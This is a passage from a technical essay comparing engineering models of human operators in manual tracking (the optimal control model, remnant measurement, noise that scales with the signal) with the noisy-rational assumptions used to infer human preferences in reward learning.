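The first two terms give the machine's expected motion, based on where the operator thinks the stick was ($\hat u$). The bracket is the difference between what the operator saw and what they expected to see. The gain $K$ sets how much this difference changes the estimate, and it is small when perception is very noisy.

A predictor then brings the old estimate up to date:

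$$\hat x(t) = e^{A\tau}p(t) + \int_{t-\tau}^{t} e^{A(t-s)}B\,\hat u(s)\,ds$$

The first term projects the machine's state forward by $\tau$ seconds, and the second adds the effect of the operator's stick movements during that time. If the dot was 3 cm off the line a fifth of a second ago and was closing at 5 cm per second, it should be about 2 cm off now. The predictor cannot account for new disturbances, so it makes up for only part of the delay.

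Next the operator needs a goal. For simple tracking, it is to keep this average cost as low as possible:

$$J = E\{e^2 + g\,\dot u^2\}$$

$E$ means the long-run average, $e$ is the error, and $g$ is a penalty on moving the stick quickly. Because the cost is quadratic and the machine is linear, the best strategy multiplies the estimate $\hat x$ by fixed gains $L$, which a computer finds by solving a matrix equation. The penalty on fast movement also makes the stick lag behind the intended position:

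$$T_N\,\dot u + u = -L\hat x + v_u$$

$T_N$ is the muscle lag and $v_u$ is motor noise, a random error in carrying out the movement.

Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, explain why the model needs motor noise. They had wanted to put all the operator's randomness into perception, but on some machines the filter could then do something no person can: calculate the machine's speed perfectly by adding up the operator's own stick movements, without using the display. Motor noise makes the operator slightly unsure what their own hand has done, so they have to keep looking at the display.

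The model describes the human with a few numbers. Kleinman gives a delay of about 0.2 seconds, plus or minus 0.05, and a muscle lag of about 0.1 seconds. Observation noise is near −20 decibels, so its power per unit of frequency is about a hundredth of the mean square of the displayed quantity. Motor noise is near −25 decibels, or about a three-hundredth of the mean square of the intended stick position. People also fail to notice movements smaller than about 0.05 degrees of visual angle, but engineers can ignore this on a good display.

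One of these limits might be a preference. Engineers set $g$ so that the muscle lag is 0.1 seconds, as though slow muscles were the cause. Kleinman and Baron point out that trained pilots rarely make rapid movements anyway, so the penalty could equally represent a dislike of jerking the stick, which would give the same equations.

### Three machines and nearly the same person

Kleinman and Baron compared the model with recordings of three or four people on each of three machines. The task was compensatory tracking, and the experimenters told them to minimise the mean-squared error. Observation noise was −20 decibels and motor noise −25 decibels throughout. The table gives the other two human constants, with the scores from Baron's later summary.

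| Machine | Delay | Muscle lag | Mean-squared error, measured / model | Mean-squared stick position, measured / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.15 s | 0.11 s | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Rate | 0.15 s | 0.08 s | 0.13 / 0.12 | 4.2 / 3.83 |
| Acceleration | 0.21 s | 0.10 s | 0.014 / 0.014 | 1.43 / 1.28 |

The errors can't be compared between machines because the disturbances differed. But on each machine, the model came close to people's score, describing function and remnant. On the rate machine, the loop had a crossover frequency of 4.8 radians per second, almost the same as the 4.75 that McRuer and Krendel report from other experiments.

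The operator integrates on one machine and differentiates on another, as the crossover model requires, although no rule specifies this. These are the best strategies for someone with a delay and noisy vision. The model also reproduces the way operators respond less strongly when the target moves too fast for them. Kleinman and Baron calculated that, with the same cost function, raising the disturbance's bandwidth from 0.5 to 8 radians per second on the acceleration machine would lower the crossover frequency from 3.2 to 2.2.

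This evidence calls for some care because the model fits very well with few adjustable numbers, but the fits are not pure predictions. Kleinman and Baron set the motor noise by matching the model to simple tracking tasks, and they chose a muscle lag of 0.08 seconds for the rate machine because it fitted slightly better than 0.1. The delay also had to be longer for the acceleration machine.

Davidson and Schmidt (1992), in *Modified Optimal Control Pilot Model for Computer-Aided Design and Analysis*, later reran the model with the same constants. On the rate and acceleration machines, the model's root-mean-square scores were within about 11% of the measured ones. On the position machine, it underestimated error by 25% and stick movement by 36%, so the close agreement in the first row of the table is less reliable than it looks.

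An earlier, simplified model with no explicit delay predicted a root-mean-square error of 0.14 on the rate machine, where people had 0.36, and 0.07 on the acceleration machine, where people had 0.12. Noisy perception and a reluctance to move the stick quickly were not enough to explain people's larger errors.

### The hovering aircraft

A harder test is to keep the human constants fixed and change the aircraft. E. W. Vinje and D. P. Miller had used a simulator to measure how well pilots could hold a vertical take-off aircraft over a spot in gusty air. Pilots moved forward or back by tilting the aircraft, so they had to control both tilt and position with one stick. Baron and Kleinman applied the optimal control model to these data in *Prediction and Analysis of Human Performance in a VTOL Hover Task*.

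The model used the same constants as in the simple tracking tasks, with a delay of 0.15 seconds. The pilot's instructions mentioned only position, but a pilot also avoids rocking the aircraft, so the model included a penalty on how fast the aircraft tilted. The size of the penalty was set from the scores on the standard version of the aircraft. On that version, the root-mean-square position error was 1.08 feet for the model and 1.16 feet for the pilot, and the stick movements were 0.63 inches for the model and 0.59 inches for the pilot.

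Then they predicted the scores for eight altered versions, with more or less drag, more or less damping of the tilt, and different responses to gusts. They did not change the simulated pilot. The predictions agreed closely with the measurements for five of the eight. Although it still concerns a single pilot, this is better evidence than the tracking fits because other people had collected the data and the human constants came from a different task.

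For each of the three cases that the model fit poorly, Baron and Kleinman blamed a different part of the model. For an aircraft that did not react to changes in speed, they thought they had set the motor noise too low. For the one with the most drag, the pilot drifted by 2.88 feet where the model predicted 2.10, and a heavier penalty on tilting removed about half of the difference. For the one with the least damping, the pilot did up to 25% better than the supposed optimum. Reducing the observation noise to −23 decibels brought every score within 10%.

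These repairs are plausible, but they show how hard it is to refute bounded optimality. An engineer can explain worse performance than the model's by a missing limit, and better performance by a limit that was too strict. The assumption is informative only when the limits come from another source and stay fixed, as they did in the five successful cases. Predictions made in advance are even better. Baron reports that Kleinman and W. R. Killingsworth predicted how pilots would land a short-runway aircraft before comparing their results with the test data, and that the agreement was very good.

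### Limits that move

The pilot of the lightly damped aircraft seems to have perceived it more accurately than usual. Kleinman and Baron had seen something similar with people tracking on an unstable machine. The best fit there had observation noise of −26 decibels, a quarter of the usual power. They calculated that a fourfold cut in noise would nearly halve the scores on this machine (lower is better), a much larger improvement than on the stable ones. They suggested that people were concentrating harder because doing so improved their scores more.

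If so, observation noise is partly a choice about effort. Kleinman described the constants describing the human as independent of the machine, and for most machines they nearly were. But pilots rated the lightly damped aircraft unsatisfactory, which suggests that the extra accuracy was unpleasant to maintain. An engineer who fixed the noise at its usual value would have missed this effort and concluded that the pilot was unusually skilled.

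People are also less careful about finding the best strategy when it makes little difference. The model assumes that operators divide their attention among displays, and that a display given half their attention has twice the observation noise. In one test that Baron reports, people controlled four rate machines at once while looking directly at only one of the four displays. Their total mean-squared error was 4.1, close to the model's prediction of 4.2, compared with 1.7 when they did the tasks separately. But on the display they were looking at, their error was 0.27, while the model predicted 0.49, because they had divided their attention differently from the model's operator. Baron's explanation is that moving attention from one task to another barely affected the overall score, so people had no strong reason to find the exact optimum and may not have got the feedback to find it.

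### The operator's picture of the machine

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ appear twice in the model. One set describes the real machine, and the other, in the filter and predictor, describes what the operator believes about it. Control engineers call the second set the internal model. They generally assumed that the two sets were identical, which was reasonable for simple machines and well-trained people. Kleinman notes that the theory does not require this assumption. Engineers gave the modelled operator a simplified internal model for the aircraft landing and for a gunsight whose behaviour changed during tracking, and the predictions were still good.

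The filter's equation suggests how people could discover that their internal model is wrong. The differences between what they see and what they expect are pure noise if the model is accurate, but have a pattern if it isn't, such as the dot repeatedly moving further than expected. Kleinman proposed that people learn to control a machine by revising their internal model until the pattern disappears. He pointed out that trained operators have lower observation noise, which fits the idea that some of beginners' apparent noise is really mistaken expectations. This is a hypothesis. Baron lists the assumption of a perfect internal model as one of the theory's weaknesses because it can cause problems when the theory is applied to people who are still learning.

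Kleinman wrote his paper for economists, to see whether the same approach could describe someone adjusting a price or a tax. He was optimistic about the framework but expected the standard constants to have little relation to economic decisions. He worried most about the internal model. An engineer can infer roughly what a good pilot believes about an aircraft from its physics, but nobody understood the economy well enough to do the same for an experienced policymaker. Kleinman recommended starting in the laboratory, with experienced economists making simple decisions.

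Preference learning has the same difficulty. A person comparing two investment plans has beliefs about what each will lead to, and the researcher usually has no record of them. The person may also get no feedback to correct those beliefs, unlike an operator who can watch a moving dot.

### Where each theory puts the mistake

A noisy-rational person evaluates every option correctly but sometimes picks the wrong one. The operator in the optimal control model always aims for the best movement, but works from late, noisy information, may misunderstand the machine, and has an unsteady hand. Both models predict imperfect behaviour, but they differ in what an observer should expect from more data.

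Random slips average out, in that the best option remains the most common choice for any $\beta$ above zero, but a delay persists however much data is collected. If a target keeps turning unpredictably, the operator's hand is late at every turn, in every recording. An observer who models this lateness as random slips will become more confident in the wrong explanation as recordings accumulate.

The optimal control model also explains some changes between tasks for which the noisy-rational model would need a new $\beta$. For example, an acceleration machine is harder to control than a rate machine, and the optimal control model predicts roughly how much worse a person with the same limits will do with it. The noisy-rational model cannot predict this because $\beta$ summarises the result of a person's limits without describing the limits themselves.

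The theories do overlap, though, because the noisy-rational model predicts the most mistakes when the options are nearly equal in value, and people in the four-display experiment departed from the optimum where doing so made little difference to their performance. The noisy-rational model is also much easier to apply, since it needs only a set of options and a reward function. The optimal control model needs equations for the machine, and no such equations exist for a choice between two essays.

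Parts of the engineering model can still apply to choices. Baron describes a study in which Levison and R. B. Tanner asked people whether a signal hidden in noise was within set limits. They kept the model's delay, perceptual noise and Kalman filter, but replaced the stick movements with the best yes-or-no decision given the filter's estimate. The model's predictions agreed well with people's answers at several noise levels. In this model, people's answers vary only because their perception does, and the decision itself isn't random. However, the question had a correct answer, which a question about preferences may not have.

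Mistaken beliefs are a bigger problem for inferring goals, because they can look exactly like preferences. Suppose someone can make one correction $u$ to an error $e$, and wants to minimise

$$(e - Ku)^2 + g u^2$$

where $K$ is how far the dot moves for each centimetre of stick. The best correction is $u = Ke/(K^2+g)$. This person doesn't mind moving the stick at all, so $g$ is 0, but they believe that $K$ is 2 when it is really 1. They push half as far as they should. An observer who assumes that they know the machine will solve $1/(1+g) = 1/2$ and conclude that $g$ is 1, meaning that they dislike moving the stick as much as they dislike the error. A person who gets a second try will see half of the error still there and can correct the belief. The observer who sees only the first push cannot tell the difference.

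### Reward learning with limits and beliefs

Several researchers in reward learning have included such limits in the human model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans et al., 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and whose preferences may reverse as a temptation gets closer. In one example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, takes a route past a doughnut shop, and gives in.

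Dividing each reward by one plus the number of steps to reach it can produce this reversal. Suppose the café is worth 10 and is seven steps away at the start, while the doughnut is worth 4 and is five steps away. The café's discounted value is then 1.25 and the doughnut's is 0.67, so the person sets off for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, two steps from the café, the doughnut's value is 4 and the café's is 3.3, so the person buys the doughnut. An algorithm that assumes consistent preferences would infer that the person had wanted a doughnut all along. Someone who foresees the problem might take a longer route to avoid the shop, and this detour is evidence that they prefer the café.

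Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together from choices. Human participants who saw the same choices explained them through similar departures from optimal behaviour. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other, but it is weaker evidence about how people choose, because the choices were made by fictional people.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy and colleagues studied people whose internal model of a machine, meaning their beliefs about how it responds, is wrong. They assumed that a person's actions are close to optimal for the machine the person thinks they are controlling. Their algorithm learns the person's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses them to interpret behaviour when the goal is unknown. It can also help the person by inferring what they expected an action to do and choosing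 the action that does it. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this method inferred people's intentions more accurately than assuming that they understood the machine. Like the tracking experiments, it depends on known goals, and it also depends on the person having the same beliefs in the new task.

Other methods infer goals and beliefs at the same time. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts by listing every combination of a goal $g$ and an initial state of the world $s_0$. Each combination starts with a weight $W$ equal to its probability before the person has done anything, and the method multiplies this by the probability of every action that the person takes:

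$$W = P(g)\,P(s_0)\times P(a_1 \mid s_0, g)\times P(a_2 \mid s_1, g)\times\cdots$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the first two actions, and $s_1$ is the state the first action leads to. The probability of each combination is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose a red key and a blue key are in two closed boxes, one in each. Someone who knows which key is where walks to the left box, and an observer who doesn't know watches them. Suppose also that people walk to the box with the key they want 90% of the time. If all four combinations of wanted key and key position were equally likely at first, there is now a 45% chance that the person wants the red key and it is on the left, and the same for the blue key. The other two combinations have a 5% chance each. The observer has learned nothing about which key the person wants, but if the left box turns out to contain the red key,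 the probability that they want red rises to 90%. Like the optimal control model, this calculation assumes that the person's beliefs are accurate. If the person had mixed up the boxes, the observer would probably infer the wrong preference.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models an animal or person who forages under uncertainty and may have wrong beliefs about the rules of the task, but acts rationally given those beliefs. The method looks for the beliefs and rewards that make the observed actions most likely. The paper tested it on a simulated forager, which shows that the method can work when its model of the forager is correct.

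The closest successors to the optimal control model come from research on human movement. In 2021, Matthias Schultheis, Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf published a method for inferring costs from the movements of someone with noisy senses and muscles. It tracks both the person's uncertainty about the world and the experimenter's uncertainty about what the person perceived. In 2023, they and Heinz Koeppl extended it to nonlinear tasks and to recordings that do not include the person's control signals. The extended method could separate perceptual uncertainty from behavioural costs even when people moved partly to get a better look. This separation matters because someone may move cautiously because they see poorly or because they dislike effort, and only the second reason reflects what they want.

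Straub and Rothkopf applied the same idea in 2022 to recordings of people following a moving target on a screen, a task similar to wartime gun laying. Earlier analyses attributed all the variation in people's tracking to perception, and made their eyesight look worse than it did in standard tests. A model that also included unsteady movement, the cost of effort and people's own beliefs about how the target moved gave estimates in line with those tests. The tests provided an independent check on the perceptual part of the model, but the researchers had no such check on the cost of effort, which they could only infer from the tracking itself.

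## Does human variability look like the noise that reward learning assumes?

The noisy-rational model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward it loses, and that one mistake gives no information about the next. Tracking experiments can test assumptions like these because people are pursuing a known goal, and the remnant measures how they departed from a linear rule.

### How engineers isolated the remnant

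To separate an operator's noise from their response, an experimenter needs a target that the operator can't predict but the experimenter knows exactly. McRuer and Krendel recommend a sum of sine waves, each completing a whole number of cycles during the run. With about ten waves, the target's movement looks random to the operator, but all of its power is at known frequencies. An operator who followed a fixed linear rule would move the stick only at those frequencies, so movement at any other frequency is remnant.

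In 1969, Levison, Baron and Kleinman, in *A Model for Human Controller Remnant*, used such targets to measure the size of the remnant. At the target's own frequencies the response and the remnant overlap, so they estimated the remnant there from its power at neighbouring frequencies. They then calculated how much noise on the display would have had the same effect:

$$\Phi_{\text{noise}} = \Phi_{\text{target}} \times \frac{\Phi_{\text{stick, remnant}}}{\Phi_{\text{stick, target}}}$$

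Each $\Phi$ is the power at one frequency. Suppose the target has a power of 10, and the stick movement has a power of 5 from following the target and 0.5 from remnant. The equivalent noise on the display then has a power of 1. The method works because the loop would amplify noise on the display as much as it amplifies the target, so the amplification cancels in the ratio. The engineer therefore doesn't need the formula for the machine or the operator.

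The remnant's spectrum also helps rule out some possible causes of the remnant. According to McRuer and Krendel, an operator who sampled the display at regular intervals would produce sharp spikes of power on either side of each target frequency, and one who followed a fixed nonlinear rule would produce spikes at multiples of those frequencies. The measured spectra were smooth, and the describing function hardly changed with the size of the target. McRuer and Krendel therefore attributed most of the remnant to random variation in the operator's gain or delay.

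This variation seems to arise before signals reach the muscles. Engineers estimated the response of the muscles and stick in two ways. Noise from the muscles would have distorted only one of the estimates, yet the two agreed. McRuer and Krendel preferred to explain the variation by a fluctuating delay rather than a fluctuating gain, since reaction times also vary from trial to trial, but they called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Levison and colleagues could not identify the physical source from their measurements either.

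The remnant can also contain deliberate actions. Pilots sometimes add a small, regular shake to the stick to smooth out the effects of a nonlinear control system. An algorithm that treated every departure from the linear rule as a mistake would misinterpret this shaking.

### The noise grows with the signal

Levison and colleagues mainly found that people's noise increases in proportion to the signal they are watching. Three people used a rate machine to track two versions of a target, one with about nine times the power of the other. When Levison and colleagues divided the noise power by the mean-squared error, they found essentially the same spectrum for both. The mean-squared error had grown in proportion to the target's power, so people produced about nine times as much noise power with the stronger target. Neither changing the target's bandwidth nor adding the random signal to the machine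 instead of the display consistently changed the relative noise.

The relative noise was also nearly the same on very different machines. Levison and colleagues expressed the noise as an error in perceiving position on the position machine and speed on the acceleration machine. The two levels agreed to within about 1 decibel, roughly the measurement error. Both were near the −20 decibels that the optimal control model uses for observation noise.

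This result helps to explain why anticipation seems to make people noisier. McRuer and Krendel summarise the remnant, relative to the mean-squared error, as

$$\frac{a}{\omega^2+9} \ \text{ without anticipation, and } \ \frac{a}{\omega^2+1} \ \text{ with it,}$$

where $a$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. For the same $a$, anticipation makes the remnant nine times as large at very low frequencies but makes almost no difference at high ones. On Levison and colleagues' account, people may perceive speed about as precisely as position, relative to its size. But small, slow errors in speed are equivalent to large errors in position.

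E. R. F. W. Crossman, who discussed the paper at the conference, called the result "the rediscovery of the decade, perhaps the century". He was referring to Weber's law, the nineteenth-century finding that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Crossman calculated that classic perception experiments implied about −17 decibels of noise. Levison replied that the same assumptions gave −35 decibels in the paper's units, about a thirtieth of the noise in the tracking data. The operators' noise therefore follows the same scaling rule as Weber's law, but the law does not by itself explain how large that noise was.

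Kleinman assumed that motor noise also grows with the size of the intended movement, and experiments on muscles support this. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, cites studies in which people pushed against a fixed object and the standard deviation of their force rose linearly with the average force. Errors in judging position by sight likewise grew in proportion to the distance from the centre of gaze.

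But some noise remains however small the signal is. McRuer and Krendel report that operators keep the loop moving slightly even when there is no target or disturbance. Levison and colleagues also found a fixed component when people watched the display from the corner of their eye. With the display 22 degrees off to one side, quadrupling the target's power had no consistent effect on the noise, whereas with people looking straight at the display it roughly quadrupled the noise. They suggested a formula with both components:

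$$\text{noise power} = A + P\sigma^2$$

The noise is $A + P\sigma^2$, where $A$ is a fixed part that depends on the display, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the signal, and $P$ is about 0.01. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the relative noise, $A/\sigma^2 + P$, which falls as the signal grows and levels off at $P$. When people could see the display clearly, their relative noise had already leveled off.

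### What a noisy-rational operator would do

The noisy-rational model has no level part in a task of this kind. Suppose that the best stick position at some moment is $u^*$, and that moving to $u$ instead raises the total future cost by $H(u-u^*)^2$. $H$ measures how steeply the cost curves upwards as the action gets worse. For a linear machine and a quadratic cost, it depends on the machine and the cost function but not on how large the error is at that moment. Using the negative of the cost as the reward, the noisy-rational formula becomes

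$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(-\beta H (u-u^*)^2\big)$$

This is a normal distribution centred on the best action, with variance $1/(2\beta H)$. If the operator has several controls, $H$ is a matrix and the covariance is $(2\beta H)^{-1}$.

The noise variance does not depend on the target. If a typical correction is 5 cm and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the relative noise is 20%. Doubling the disturbance makes the typical correction 10 cm but leaves the noise at 1 cm, so the relative noise falls to 10%. If the noise were proportional to the correction, its standard deviation would rise to 2 cm and the relative noise would stay at 20%.

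In the experiment with nine times the power, the target's movements were three times as large. The relative noise power did not fall, though it would have fallen to roughly a ninth if the noise had been fixed and most of the error had come from the target. The noisy-rational model can match this result only if $\beta$ falls to a ninth, so a $\beta$ calibrated on the smaller movements would be nine times too high for the larger ones. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ was more damaging than underestimating it.

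A defender of the model could reply that the operator judges errors relative to how much the target usually moves. $H$ would then fall to a ninth of its value, and $\beta$ could stay the same. The recordings can't exclude this, because only the product $\beta H$ affects the noise. But the reward function would depend on how rough the conditions are, which is awkward if we want to learn it in one setting and use it in another.

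The kind of noise also affects what a sensible person should do. If the noise is fixed, moving the stick less doesn't reduce it. If it grows with the movement, a gentler correction is also a more accurate one, and in Todorov's equations this has the same effect as an extra penalty on effort. Consider someone who makes one correction $u$ to an error $e$, with noise whose standard deviation is $c$ times the correction. Their average cost is

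$$(e-u)^2 + g u^2 + c^2u^2$$

and the best correction is $u = e/(1+g+c^2)$. With no dislike of effort ($g=0$) and a large noise of $c=0.5$, they should correct 80% of the error. An observer who assumed fixed noise would infer that $g$ is 0.25. Recording many corrections of different sizes would expose the mistake, because the larger ones would be more scattered. The effect is also small when the noise is small, since $c=0.1$ changes the correction by only 1%.

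### Raising the stakes of a choice

The same difference between fixed and proportional noise applies to choices. In the earlier example, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the stakes double, so that A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, it predicts 88%. To make the noise proportional, divide the difference in reward by a noise level that grows with the average reward $\bar r$:

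$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[r(A)-r(B)]/(k\bar r)\big)}$$

With $k = 0.4$, the noise level is 1 in the original choice and 2 after the stakes double. People choose A 73% of the time in both cases. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to a mix of low-stakes and high-stakes choices would therefore underestimate the reward differences between the high-stakes options.

The tracking data can't show which formula is right for choices, because they concern seeing and moving. Proportional noise also needs a natural zero, which in tracking is the line on the screen. Rewards inferred from comparisons don't have one, because only their differences matter. Yet in the proportional version, adding 100 to the rewards of both options would reduce the 73% to 51%. Before applying the formula to essays, a researcher would have to decide what an essay of zero value is. It would be better to start with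 choices between sums of money, where the zero is obvious.

### Where people vary most

The noisy-rational model does better at predicting where variability occurs. Its variance, $1/(2\beta H)$, is smaller when errors matter more. McRuer and Krendel's pilots followed this pattern. They varied a lot at low frequencies, where errors mattered little, but very little near crossover or when controlling an unstable machine.

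A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose someone presses on a plate with two fingers, and the forces $u_1$ and $u_2$ should add up to 10 newtons. The cost is

$$(u_1+u_2-10)^2 + 0.1\,(u_1^2+u_2^2)$$

where the second term is a mild dislike of effort. Pressing harder with both fingers changes the total, and the cost curves upwards steeply. Shifting force from one finger to the other leaves the total unchanged, and only the effort term resists it. The noisy-rational model predicts 21 times as much variance in how people share the force as in the total they produce, with both measured on the same scale.

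But the same pattern would arise even if people did not choose their actions randomly. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) addresses how people reliably achieve a goal with movements that rarely repeat in detail. It shows that the best strategy under uncertainty is to allow variability that does not affect the task. In the finger example, noise from the body would disturb both the total force and how the fingers share it, but the person would choose to correct only the total, so the sharing would keep varying.

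The two explanations lead to similar conclusions about the person's goal, since in both cases people leave alone what doesn't matter to them. But the feedback theory predicts that more noise in the muscles would cause more variation, mostly in how the fingers share the force, whereas a noisy-rational person's $\beta$ gives no reason to expect a change.

Pilots also sometimes ignore small errors. McRuer and Krendel call this an "indifference threshold". In many flying tasks, the pilot does nothing until the aircraft has drifted past some limit, and then makes a correction. This fits the idea that people save effort when errors have little consequence, but it produces a regular pattern of waiting and acting rather than random scatter around the best action.

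### Errors that last

On the position and acceleration machines, the operator's noise was approximately white. In white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, the error at one moment gives no information about the error at the next. This supports the noisy-rational assumption of independent errors, but only for noise measured at the display. The operator's own response smooths the noise before it reaches the stick, so a deviation there persists from one moment to the next.

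An algorithm that samples the stick position often can therefore count the same error several times. Passing white noise through a muscle lag of 0.1 seconds gives errors a correlation of $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, between samples taken 0.05 seconds apart. If feedback is ignored, the 20 samples from one second contain about as much information about the average stick position as five independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the algorithm overconfident, as if it had about four times as much data.

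The describing function captures the most persistent deviations, so the remnant excludes a pilot's constant delay or unusually low gain. It also excludes the consistent low-frequency habits that McRuer and Krendel called "style", to the extent that they are linear. Engineers could separate habits from noise because they knew the target. The noisy-rational model has only $\beta$ to account for both habits and noise.

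Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan addressed this problem in a 2022 paper on the Boltzmann policy distribution. The noisy-rational model usually makes a new random draw for every action or trajectory. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assumed that a person draws a whole policy, with better policies more likely, and keeps to it. Their model starts with a distribution over policies and updates it from the person's actions, so it can learn, for example, that a person always takes the longer route.

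Whether errors are independent makes a large difference when someone repeats a choice. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a person values route A above B by 1 or B above A by 1. The observer sees the person take B ten times. With $\beta = 1$ and independent errors, each trip multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.7, and ten trips multiply them by about 22,000. If the person picked B on the first day and has followed it out of habit since, the other nine trips add no evidence, and the odds should be multiplied by only 2.7 in total.

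Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted people's behaviour about as well as models trained by imitating human players, and needed far less human data. This is good evidence that people's deviations are consistent enough to be worth modelling. But the researchers knew the game's reward, so the test did not show that the method could recover an unknown one.

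### Errors shared by similar options

The noisy-rational model also assumes that errors are independent across the options within a choice. Its formula is equivalent to adding a separate random error, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, to each option's value and picking the option with the highest total. This is why adding an exact copy of B reduces the predicted share of people choosing A. The copy gets its own random error, which gives B a second chance to have the highest total.

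The problem is worse for movements, because almost every path has many near copies. Suppose someone can carry a cup around either side of a table, both sides are equally good, and an algorithm's list of options contains nine similar paths on the left and one on the right. The formula predicts that the person will go left 90% of the time. The algorithm therefore learns little about their preferences if they go left, and too readily infers a preference for the right if they go right.

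Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction in *LESS is More* (2020). They divide each path's weight by its total similarity to all the paths on the list:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two paths are. In this example, it is 1 for near copies and 0 for paths on opposite sides, so each path on the left has a ninth of its original weight and the prediction returns to 50%. In a user study, the corrected model explained people's choices better than the usual formula. It also inferred rewards more accurately in simple simulations where the true reward was known, and Bobu and colleagues applied it to demonstrations with a robot arm. However, someone still has to choose the similarity measure, and two paths it rates as similar may differ in a way the person cares about.

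### Reliability that depends on the situation

If noise grows with the signal, a single person's $\beta$ should change from moment to moment as the error changes. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state $s$, so that someone can be clumsy in one part of a task and skilled in another:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, r(s)\Big)$$

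For a single person, the data constrain only the product of reliability $\beta(s)$ and reward $r(s)$, so a low value of either can explain the same behaviour. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill. In an illustrative grid world, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly. Lerner planned tests on Overcooked recordings from 88 people but did not complete them, so there is no evidence yet that the model describes human errors.

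The formula can also make a difficult state look attractive. Suppose one route passes through a state with a reward of −2 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, and another passes through a state with a reward of −1 and a $\beta$ of 1. The weighted rewards are −0.2 and −1, so the model predicts that people will take the worse route 69% of the time. This is a consistent preference for states where the person is unreliable, which is not what clumsiness usually means. Applying $\beta(s)$ to the choice among actions within each state would avoid the problem, because the actions being compared would all share the same coefficient.

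### When annotators disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people, and Bradley-Terry treats their disagreements as random errors around a shared reward. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 conference paper by Michael Zhang and colleagues, examined why annotators disagreed in collections of language-model comparisons. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style, rather than simple mistakes. Some methods described earlier, such as the one in *Labels have Human Values*, allow for disagreement that isn't random.

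Collecting only one answer per person hides the difference between noise and disagreement. Suppose 73% of annotators choose response A. Every annotator might slightly prefer A and choose it 73% of the time, or 73% might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model would fit the same reward difference in both cases, even though in the second case 27% of annotators would be unhappy with a system that always gave them A.

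Asking everyone the same question twice would help distinguish noise from firm preferences. People would repeat their first answer 61% of the time if their answers were independent noise, and every time if they were firm preferences. Control engineers could replay the same sum of sine waves without the operator recognising it, but an annotator may well remember the question and repeat an answer that was a guess the first time.

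## Can a person's goal be recovered from what they do?

Even if an observer has averaged out a person's random errors and knows exactly how that person responds in every situation, several goals may explain the responses equally well. More recordings of the same task will not separate them. Control engineers met this problem decades before reward learning existed. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the cost functions under which a given controller would be optimal. He considered a linear machine with one control, a fixed linear rule and a quadratic cost, and assumed that the controller can measure the machine's full state.

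### What a single gain can reveal

On a rate machine, $dx/dt = u$, where $x$ is the error and $u$ is the stick position. Suppose the person's dissatisfaction at each moment is $qx^2 + ru^2$, where the weight $q$ is how much they mind the error and $r$ is how much they mind using the stick.

Call the lowest possible total future cost $Px^2$. It changes at the rate $2Pxu$, so the best stick position minimises

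$$qx^2 + ru^2 + 2Pxu$$

The minimum is at $u = -(P/r)x$. Its value there must be zero, because under the best strategy the future cost falls exactly as fast as the person pays it. That gives $P = \sqrt{qr}$, and the best rule is

$$u = -\sqrt{q/r}\;x$$

The gain is the only number we can learn from a recording of this person. If the gain is 3, then $q$ is nine times $r$, but the weights could be 9 and 1 or 18 and 2. This ambiguity is harmless because doubling both weights doesn't change any decision.

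A less obvious ambiguity arises if the cost includes a term $2sxu$, with $s$ positive. This term lowers the cost when the person pushes the dot towards the line and raises it when they push the dot away. Yet the best gain is still $\sqrt{q/r}$. Since $u$ is the dot's speed, $2xu$ is the rate at which $x^2$ changes, so for any strategy that ends on the line, the term's total depends only on the starting error. With $q = 9$, $r = 1$, $s = 2$ and a starting error of 1, the term reduces the total cost of every such strategy by 2, and the lowest total cost falls from 3 to 1. So we can't tell from the recording whether the person enjoys correcting errors.

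### A delay that looks like a dislike of effort

These ambiguities remain even when the observer has the right model of the person. A missing limit causes a different kind of trouble. Take an operator who cares only about the error, has a delay of 0.2 seconds, and keeps a phase margin of 45 degrees. The margin is $\pi/2 - K\tau$, where $K$ is the gain, so

$$K = \frac{\pi/4}{0.2} \approx 3.9 \text{ per second}$$

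An analyst who ignores the delay has to explain why the gain isn't higher. Someone with no delay and no dislike of effort would use an unlimited gain, so the analyst attributes the limit to effort and infers $r/q = 1/K^2 \approx 0.065$. At that ratio, the operator seems to mind driving the dot at 1 cm per second about as much as an error of a quarter of a centimetre, although the true weight on effort is zero. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and the same margin, the inferred weight would be 0.146, and a person with this longer delay would seem to dislike effort more than twice as much.

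It might seem that the 45-degree margin is itself a preference, perhaps for caution. But an operator with this delay has little reason to choose another. If white noise of strength $W$ pushes the dot around, and the operator can only multiply the late error by a gain, the mean-squared error is

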